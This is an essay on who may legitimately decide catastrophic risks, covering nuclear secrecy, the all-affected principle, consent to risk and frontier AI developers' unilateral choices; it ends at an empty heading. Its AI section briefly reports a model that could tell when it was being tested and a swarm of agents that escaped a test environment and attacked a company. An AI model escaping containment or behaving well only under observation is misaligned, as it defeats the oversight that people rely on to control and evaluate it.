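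Secrecy does more damage to elections. Suppose most voters want to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. No candidate can openly promise this, because the promise would ruin the threat. A candidate who is bluffing has to sound like one who means it, so a vote for either is weak evidence of what the public accepts. Officials also keep more secret than deterrence requires. American officials denied accidents and understated costs, and the country's nuclear documents now take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time voters cannot punish anyone responsible.

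Other limits on democratic control would remain under any strategy. Citizens can resist a conventional war by refusing to enlist or to work in arms factories, but a nuclear strike needs only a few people and is over too quickly for anyone to stop it. If the other side retaliates, there may be no courts or elections left to hold the leaders to account. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states were perfect democracies, only their own citizens would have a vote on weapons that threaten everyone. The United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons in the Netherlands in the 1980s, despite the largest protests in Dutch history. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that governments could still make nuclear policy much more democratic.

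Her distinction is useful for other catastrophic risks. Nobody has to approve a pathogen experiment or release an AI model within minutes, so the best excuse for sole authority doesn't apply. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since publishing the details of a dangerous pathogen could help someone make it. Legislatures can partly solve this by having members or inspectors with security clearance read what the public cannot. Foreigners' lack of a vote is as much of a problem for an experiment as for a warhead, and no reform inside one country will give them one.

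### Cremer and Kemp on who defines the danger

Voters can also lose influence at an earlier stage, when a small group of people decides what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make this complaint about the academic study of existential risk. They call its dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It combines three beliefs:

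- transhumanism, which sees value in humans developing into enhanced or digital beings;
- total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being, so that more happy people make a better world;
- strong longtermism, on which the best choice, at least in some situations, is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He ties that potential to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, humans living sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a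 nuclear war. Toby Ord defines existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential" without specifying what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that in practice he has similar hopes in mind, such as expansion into space.

Cremer and Kemp think few people share the total utilitarian and transhumanist outlook they see in existential risk research. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association had 760 responses, 90% from men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and it receives a good deal of money from billionaires. This is strong evidence about who does the research but weaker evidence about what everyone else believes. They admit that nobody knows how many people would accept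 transhumanist ideas if asked.

Cremer and Kemp also concede that being unrepresentative does not make a view false, but argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral view is right, particularly when its holders advise governments. They expect the objection that these are only scholars, and answer that a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General have already taken up the field's ideas. The definition of existential risk matters for policy because someone who sees a halt to technology as a catastrophe will be slow to recommend one. Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp observe that he recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

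Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the danger that attempts to prevent a catastrophe create. Governments have often taken powers during emergencies and then kept them, and extinction is the largest emergency anyone can invoke. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a device that carries cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop someone about to use a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers take this as a thought experiment about a hypothetical technology, but Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and they fear that an aspiring dictator would find it useful. Their main historical example is nuclear weapons, because the fear of sudden war helped to justify presidential launch authority and vast secrecy.

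Cremer and Kemp propose studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable, and stating moral assumptions openly. They want researchers with more varied backgrounds and values. Above all, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies for reducing risk, and researchers to wait for the wider public's approval, since ordinary people will bear the risk. In their summary for the 2024 reissue, they add that the dominant approach suits elites who contribute to the danger.

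The separation they propose seems workable for extinction, which they accept nearly everyone wants to avoid. A virologist can estimate the chance that a pathogen kills everyone without deciding whether humans should colonize space. Their case for democracy as a safeguard is less convincing. They say that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform groups of better individuals, and that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But greater accuracy helps mainly with estimating risk, not with deciding how much to accept. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, their own example of an abusive emergency law, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an emergency, frightened voters may support the same measures as their government. An assembly with weeks to hear evidence might resist such measures better than a legislature under pressure, which is a reason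 to set one up before the emergency.

### Voters and the future

The most common doubt about letting voters decide is that they care too little about the future. Van Buuren mentions voters' short-term thinking as one reason effective policy and popular consent can conflict, and Porter and Gibbons rely on a similar claim in their argument from human survival.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the public is often more cautious than its rulers. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Citizens' assemblies on the climate have recommended far-reaching changes, including laws against the destruction of ecosystems. Many commentators complain that people are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This evidence answers the charge that voters are indifferent to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they would pay much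 to prevent one, since survey respondents don't have to pay for the action they support.

The objection that voters discount the future is much stronger when the danger falls mainly on later generations, as with buried nuclear waste, than when it falls within voters' own lifetimes. If Ord's one-in-six estimate is spread evenly over the century, someone with forty years left to live has about a 7% chance of seeing a catastrophe. A voter who believed that estimate could want something done even without caring about posterity.

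Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman take a middle position. They hold that governments should spend on preventing catastrophes what their citizens' own valuations justify. Regulators already value safety measures in this way, with a figure called the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that each of a country's 100 million citizens would pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next decade by 1 in 10,000:

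100 million × $1,000 = $100 billion

The programme would save 10,000 lives on average. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is $100 billion, so the government should go ahead if the programme costs $60 billion but not if it costs $150 billion.

This gives a government a reason to act that doesn't depend on the contested beliefs Cremer and Kemp criticize. It also limits what a government may demand, whereas Bostrom's reasoning sets almost no limit. He calculates that if there is a 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. A government that accepted this calculation could justify taking nearly everything from the people who elected it.

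The cost-benefit approach still relies on experts to estimate how much the programme reduces the risk. If the true reduction is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the same valuations justify spending only about $10 billion. The approach can guide how much a government spends on safety, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory may create the danger. It also includes only the valuations of the citizens who pay. If the programme reduced the risk by 1 in 10,000 for all 8 billion people, it would save 800,000 lives on average, and 790,000 of them would be foreigners whose valuations were left out.

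## The case for requiring the consent of those exposed

A government that leaves foreigners out when it calculates the benefits of safety can also leave them out when it creates a danger. Suppose a country holds a fair referendum on an experiment that might kill everyone, and 60% of its voters approve. Most of the people at risk live elsewhere, and it makes little difference to them whether a panel of virologists or a foreign majority approved the experiment. Defenders of consent conclude that neither had the right to approve it without the agreement of the people exposed. That agreement could come through a vote, in which some of them might be outvoted, or through individual consent, which anyone could refuse.

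### Everyone the decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, bringing milder weather to some regions and worse storms to others. Even if the United States were well governed and its citizens wanted the project, people in the countries it harmed would have no democratic way to influence it, and in the novel their governments send spies and soldiers.

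Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, arrives at the all-affected-interests principle by asking who should belong to an electorate. Voters cannot settle that by voting, because someone must first decide who votes on it. If any answer would do, a state that denied most of its people the vote because of their race could call itself a democracy. Most countries give the vote to people who share a territory or a history, and Goodin thinks this makes some sense because neighbours' actions affect one another. On that reasoning, the shared interests are what matter, and they can extend across borders. A country's fishing quota binds only its own boats, for example, but it also changes the catch of foreign boats.

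Identifying who is affected by a decision is hard. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines a choice in which one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those actually affected may vote, nobody knows who the voters are until the vote is over. Goodin therefore would give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Because money spent on one thing could have gone to something else, and almost anything could be on the agenda, he concludes that ideally nearly everyone in the world would vote on nearly everything.

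Many readers take that as proof that the principle is flawed. Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern wording, had similar worries. A Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Lagerspetz objects that a principle with this result is no use for drawing boundaries between electorates, which was why people wanted it. He also worries that if a decision matters to a thousand people and a million others may vote on it, the thousand are no longer in charge of their own affairs. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out, but Lagerspetz points out that people often vote on prejudice or trivial interests.

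These objections are much weaker when the risk is extinction. Everyone is affected, so people with nothing at stake cannot outvote those with something at stake, and nobody has to decide which living people count as affected. Unequal stakes also matter less. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that people's votes should count for more the more a decision affects their interests. A twenty-year-old arguably has more to lose than an eighty-year-old, but no sensible weighting would confine the vote to a single country. Giving a vote to everyone affected can therefore be right for extinction risk even if it is implausible for decisions such as school budgets.

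### Only those under the decision's authority

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to the authority of whoever decides. Lagerspetz illustrates it with the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to sit in the legislature. The principle explains why a vote matters, since governments enforce their commands, and it gives a much smaller electorate. A government that approves a dangerous experiment commands its own residents to put up with it but gives no commands to foreigners, so foreigners get no vote.

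Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that even the principle of giving a vote to everyone subject to the law now extends beyond national borders. Many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for planning terrorism or counterfeiting their currency, so those foreigners should have a vote, at least on the laws that apply to them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) interpret the principle as sympathetically as they can and still find problems with it. Neither argument does much to justify a vote for someone in Lagos who might die because of an experiment in California, since a laboratory's licence is not a law that binds her.

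A defender of the all-subjected principle can answer that a foreigner exposed to a risk needs protection from harm, and that a vote is a poor way to provide it. When smoke from a factory drifts across a border, the neighbours can demand damages without joining the electorate that licensed the factory. Similarly, Goodin's 2007 paper accepts that a worldwide vote on everything is impossible and suggests that international law could instead require compensation for outsiders. Compensation is a good answer for smoke, but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Any protection for foreigners against this kind of risk has to be in place before the activity starts.

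No existing institution could hold a world vote. Lagerspetz notes that this doesn't make a national vote the next best option, because the reasons against giving a decision to the whole world may also be reasons against leaving it to one state. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, suggests a more modest route. Within countries, limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding the sovereign to account came long before universal suffrage. A world that followed the same order would begin by limiting the dangers that a government or company may create for outsiders and requiring it to answer to them. Fung and Gray list other forms of influence short of a vote, such as the right to speak at a hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review the effects on everyone affected. Some people would also treat worldwide surveys as a substitute for consent.

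A world vote would only partly answer the original complaint. If 51% of humanity approved the experiment, the other 49% would face the same chance of death as before, imposed on them by a larger group of people.

### A right not to be exposed to risk

Consent in the stricter sense gives each person a right that no majority can override. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from such rights, which form a boundary around each person that others may not cross without permission. Killing someone crosses that boundary, and Nozick asks how small the chance of killing someone can be and still cross it. He admits that he cannot find a principled answer. He considers setting a limit on expected harm, but people who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If there is no minimum harm, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum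 probability. Umbers's claim that nobody has a right against tiny risks may well be correct, but anyone who accepts it needs a reason for where they draw the line.

If every risk, however small, required the consent of those exposed, everyone could block everyone else and ordinary life would stop, as Sven Ove Hansson (2004) shows in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. I could forbid you to drive because it slightly raises my chance of dying in an accident, and you could forbid my coal fire because it slightly damages your health. Barbara Fried (2015) similarly concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that moral principles that don't allow adding up harms and benefits across people would rule out all action if applied to the everyday conduct that causes nearly all accidental harm.

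A veto on catastrophic risks alone would not block cars or coal fires, but any one of 8 billion people could still stop the experiment that Ines supports, whether because they hate vaccines or because they want a bribe. The 200,000 people whom the medicines would have saved never agreed to that either. A ban may be the right decision, but a rule that lets any one person impose it is hard to defend as respect for consent.

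Nozick considers two ways to permit a risky action without asking everyone first. The person who takes the risk could pay whoever is actually harmed, or could pay everyone exposed, whether or not the harm occurs. Payment afterwards does little for people who have died, so for deadly risks he thinks that paying everyone exposed may be the next best thing. With a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and $10 million for each statistical life, the bill would be:

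1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 per person

$10 × 8 billion people = $80 billion

A charge like that would stop many careless projects and still let a very valuable one go ahead. It would also be enormously cumbersome to collect and distribute, as Nozick says of payments for risk in general. Nor is paying it really the same as getting consent. If anyone may cross a boundary by paying full compensation, the person who crosses gets the whole gain from the exchange, whereas someone free to refuse could have bargained for more, and some people would refuse at any price.

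### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson treats freedom from risks that other people impose as a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. He works out what counts as a good enough reason by correcting a series of rules.

1. The risk is outweighed by a greater benefit to somebody. This is too permissive, because it lets some people profit from endangering others.
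2. The risk is outweighed by a greater benefit to the person exposed. This is too strict, because I gain nothing from most strangers' driving.
3. Several people face the same risk, and each gains from the arrangement. This permits driving, since I may drive as well, but it forbids most other exchanges. Suppose I live beside a factory whose product I never use, while you live beside a factory that makes something I do use, and you use what my neighbour makes. We each bear a risk for the other, but the risks are different.
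4. The risk belongs to a social system that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This permits exchanges between the two factories. It also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be with no society at all.

His final rule adds fairness, so the system must leave the exposed person better off and give them a fair share of its advantages. Whoever creates the risk must then justify exposing this particular person, and showing that total benefits outweigh total risks is not enough.

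Hansson's rule could be used to defend a risk of extinction, but the defense is weak on fairness. The rule allows benefits to come from elsewhere in the system, so a defender might argue that a dangerous experiment is one small part of scientific research, which as a whole has made nearly everyone safer. But unlike drivers, who endanger one another, a handful of laboratories can endanger a farmer in Malawi who will never be able to endanger them. She would have to receive her fair share in some other form, such as free access to the resulting medicines. A promise that the benefits will eventually reach her would not be enough, because the lower class in Hansson's example also receives some benefits.

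Exchanging risks also assumes that the system of exchange survives. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death, since everyone gains the same freedom. Nozick objects that children who die from these risks never get to use that freedom. This unfairness is serious but limited in ordinary life, whereas extinction would extend it to every child alive. Hansson adds that expected deaths are a reliable guide to road safety because accidents even out over the years, but that the losses from a nuclear war never would.

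Hansson's rule could permit a very small extinction risk taken to avert a larger danger to everyone, but not one taken mainly for investors' profit. Most real cases will fall between these two. Hansson does not say who should judge whether the system is equitable, but the right protects nobody if the laboratory judges its own case.

### Consent that nobody actually gives

Another way around the veto is to consider what people would agree to if they were reasonable, whether or not anyone asks them. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time. They would save one person's life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, because no single headache sufferer has an objection as strong as the dying person's.

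Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the other children, so about 1,000 of them would die.

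Frick judges the vaccines *ex ante*, by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Anyone who cared only about one child, whichever child it was, would choose the risky vaccine. A contractualist who judges *ex post*, by the outcome, would choose the safe one, because some children given the risky vaccine will almost certainly die, and a dead child has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg.

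Both approaches have awkward results. Judging by outcomes seems to forbid aviation, because over enough flights a crash will kill someone on the ground, and that person's objection is stronger than any passenger's objection to a slower journey. Rüger objects that judging by prospects makes too much depend on what people happen not to know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weak box or permanently disfigure the other 25, which would lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists tell you to save her. If the glass is opaque, so that nobody knows who is where, each hostage has better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change the right answer.

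Extinction adds another difficulty because everyone lives or everyone dies, and most likely everyone lives, whereas the children's fates are independent, so some deaths are nearly certain. Suppose a research programme on dangerous viruses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and its vaccines would save 8 million lives on average over the next decade. The vaccines could go to everyone or only to one person in ten.

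| | Vaccines for everyone | Vaccines for one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each recipient's chance of dying of infection | 10 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| Rise in everyone's chance of dying because of the programme | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Net effect on each recipient | 9 in 10,000 safer | 99 in 10,000 safer |
| Net effect on each other person | (no others) | 1 in 10,000 less safe |
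| Expected lives saved | 8 million | 8 million |
| Expected lives lost | 800,000 | 800,000 |

If everyone gets the vaccines, everyone's prospects improve, so Frick's approach favours the programme. Tom would object, because he refuses to risk all of humanity for a gain of this size. Hansson doubts that hypothetical consent can settle such a disagreement, since nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree on which risks to allow. Judging by the outcome doesn't clearly support Tom either. If the worst happens, 8 billion people have an objection to dying, but contractualists consider each objection separately, and each is only as strong as that of one person who dies of an infection the vaccines would have prevented. A theory that doesn't add up people's objections has trouble explaining why extinction is worse than a single death, unless perhaps it uses numbers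 to break ties.

If only one person in ten gets the vaccines, the expected totals stay the same, so Ines has no reason to change her mind. But 7.2 billion people bear the danger without benefiting. Hansson's rule forbids this unless they receive a fair return in some other way. Frick's approach may still allow it, because a recipient loses 99 chances in 10,000 if the programme stops, whereas an outsider loses only 1 in 10,000 if it continues, so the recipient has the stronger claim. A contractualist can reply that people have a stronger objection to someone endangering them than to someone failing to help them. That seems correct, but the reply relies on the right against risk that hypothetical consent was supposed to replace.

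### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot vote or refuse consent. Lagerspetz therefore leaves them out of the all-affected principle, which gives rights of participation to people who are able to take part. He says that someone may speak for their interests, and that decisions may be better for it, but that nobody can fully represent people who cannot authorize their representative. Hypothetical consent looks more promising because it does not require anyone to be present.

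Requiring the consent of those exposed runs into what philosophers call the non-identity problem when some of them are not yet born. Large decisions affect who meets whom and when people have children, so they change which people come to exist. Imagine that Amara, born in 2090, exists only because her grandparents met while working on a virus programme that the government had approved. She has a good life, but she lives near a store of dangerous viruses that the programme left behind. If the government had refused the programme, she would never have lived. It is hard to say that the approval made her worse off, or that she would have rejected it.

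One way around this is to attach the duty to whoever will be alive, as building rules protect tenants who have not yet moved in. The builder doesn't need to know who they will be, and can't defend an unsafe building by saying that a safer one would have attracted different tenants. This gives Amara's generation a claim against the store of viruses, so requiring consent helps protect future people from inheriting a dangerous world. It doesn't help people whom extinction prevents from ever existing, because they would never be there to have a claim.

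Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations. The best-known example is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, which the Welsh legislature created in the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, and can review their work and make recommendations. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the matter. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticized plans for a new motorway near Newport. The Welsh government dropped the scheme in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage, and it is hard to tell how much her criticism affected the decision.

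Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who cannot forbid anything. The office covers only Welsh public bodies, so it would have no power over a private laboratory in another country. Similar offices have not always lasted. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and did not renew it after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary had a separate ombudsman for future generations from 2008, but folded the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012. Judges in some countries have also heard claims on behalf of future generations, and they have more power to enforce their decisions.

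Even a commissioner with a veto would have to guess what future people want. They might be grateful for a risk that brought them better medicine, or horrified that anyone took it. A child's guardian faces similar uncertainty, but the child can complain once grown, and a court can replace a bad guardian in the meantime. Future people can't complain to the commissioner or have a bad one replaced, so the commissioner answers only to the living, who have an interest in taking the risk.

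## The case for leaving the decision to developers, and the charge of unilateralism

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not need the consent of the people they may endanger. Some laws apply to them, but they mostly decide for themselves whether their next model is safe enough to build. They argue that the decision is safer with them than with anyone else who could make it now, and rarely claim a right to endanger anyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the fullest version of this argument, though he concedes a good deal to his critics.

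### What developers say for themselves

Developers understand their own models best, and a government agency that wanted to know what a new model can do would have to ask them. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, engineers have much more influence over the danger than an outsider who can only accept or refuse a given probability.

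This is a good reason to involve developers, but they could do the same careful work under a limit someone else set. The argument also depends on how well they understand their models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Amodei lists expertise among the reasons to fear companies like his. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, know the models best and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

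Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. On a podcast in February 2026, he said representative governments might one day have input into the written principles that guide Claude, but that he wouldn't do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratically elected governments, and that this would take years.

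The slowness of governments can justify a company in acting without permission for a while. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient based on what the patient would probably want, but has to ask the patient once they wake up. A company that relies on this argument should therefore welcome whatever oversight arrives and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, points out that Amodei expects oversight to take years but thinks that extremely powerful AI could exist as soon as next year. On that timetable, companies would make the most important decision before governments could oversee it.

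Inventors also don't normally need permission. The public didn't vote on whether to allow the telephone or the web browser, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this default as "permissionless innovation", with an exception for inventions that someone can show would seriously harm society. Governments already reverse the default for new drugs and aircraft, which makers must show to be safe before selling them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance with AI rules to be mandatory, as it is in those two industries, and wants regulators to be able to block a release or training run that carries an unacceptable risk. So Amodei, the most prominent defender of building the technology, doesn't rely on the inventor's freedom to build it.

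The last argument is that delay costs lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay costs 6 million lives. The chance of extinction that would cost as many expected lives is:

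6,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.075%

A year's delay is therefore justified, even to someone who counts only people now alive, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on making models safer could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these figures, anyone who thinks extinction is a sizeable part of that risk should find a year's delay easy to justify. The argument from lost lives succeeds against a ban lasting decades, or against a delay that a less careful company would use to catch up.

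### The gamble that nobody agreed to

In 2023 Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has given figures between 10% and 20% for similar outcomes. These are rough guesses, and "badly" covers more than extinction. Still, no regulator would license a power station whose owner gave similar odds of disaster.

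Some of their employees are equally worried. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel compelled to race because they believe someone less careful will get there first. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" which nobody should settle in a company's internal chat. Coxon left before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial motive to exaggerate. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what the pressure would do later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*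 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Outsiders had been making the same complaint for years. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to the proposal for a pause, but it doesn't address the complaint about unelected leaders.

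The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asks for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely and controllably. The signatories want experts to judge the risk and the public to decide whether to accept it, rather than leaving either task to developers.

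In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development in case the world needs them, but they did not ask for a slowdown at that point. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

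Amodei's essay followed in September. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised evaluators that access (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

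Lovely objected in November that "no one voted for this" and that nobody would if given the chance. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, whereas Amodei says only that society must have a say in how people use it. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to the idea of governments having a say in its use. Lovely offers no proof that the public would refuse, and people might well accept some risk in exchange for cures. But that uncertainty is a reason to ask them rather than let the company assume their answer.

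### When the race argument works

Developers can answer that the gamble would go ahead without them. Stephen Downes, an education researcher, quotes Anthropic's version of this argument in his 2026 commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic said that if one laboratory paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is", but there would still be no wider deliberation. The general argument is that a careful company should take part in something dangerous because a careless one would otherwise take its place.

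An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose that a careless company would build a very powerful system with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful company would do it with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins, it has a 60% chance of finishing first:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

Everyone is safer than if the careless company had been alone. But a new competitor also makes the others hurry. If both companies cut their safety work to keep up, the risks might rise to 15% and 30%:

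0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21%

Now the world would have been slightly better off if the careful company had stayed out, even though it is still twice as safe as its rival.

Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can pull others up with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the first effect is strong enough to make up for the second because of what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He says running both races is a bad deal if the safest practice in the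 industry is still inadequate. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic, so this part of the case relies largely on the judgement of Amodei, who has a great deal to gain from the argument.

The argument also fails when every company uses it. Five companies may each sincerely believe they are the most careful, but at most one can be right. If all five race to keep the others from winning, none has displaced a careless company, and all have less time. Coxon complained that his colleagues used an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

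Whether companies can escape the race depends on what they would gain by racing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual diagnosis, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too and catch a hare. The figures in the table are the value of each result to your own company.

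| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 7 | 4 |

Slowing down is the better choice if you think there is more than a 57% chance that your rival will do the same. Reliable evidence that the rival will slow down could therefore end the race without anyone forcing the companies to stop. If the 7 were a 12, racing would always be the better choice, even if you trusted your rival to slow down. Politicians who say that whoever wins at AI wins everything are assuming the 12. In a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes, the outcome depends on similar quantities, including the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control.

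The outside evaluators are supposed to supply the evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. In a newsletter on the same essay, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and write the thresholds they apply.

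Other critics worry that an agreement would reduce competition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that it would protect established companies from newcomers, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Even an honest agreement would let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and five companies have no more right than one to accept a 5% risk for the rest of the world.

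One company can also slow down without waiting for the rest. By November Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, so its managers evidently thought a delay by a single company can be useful.

### The unilateralist's curse

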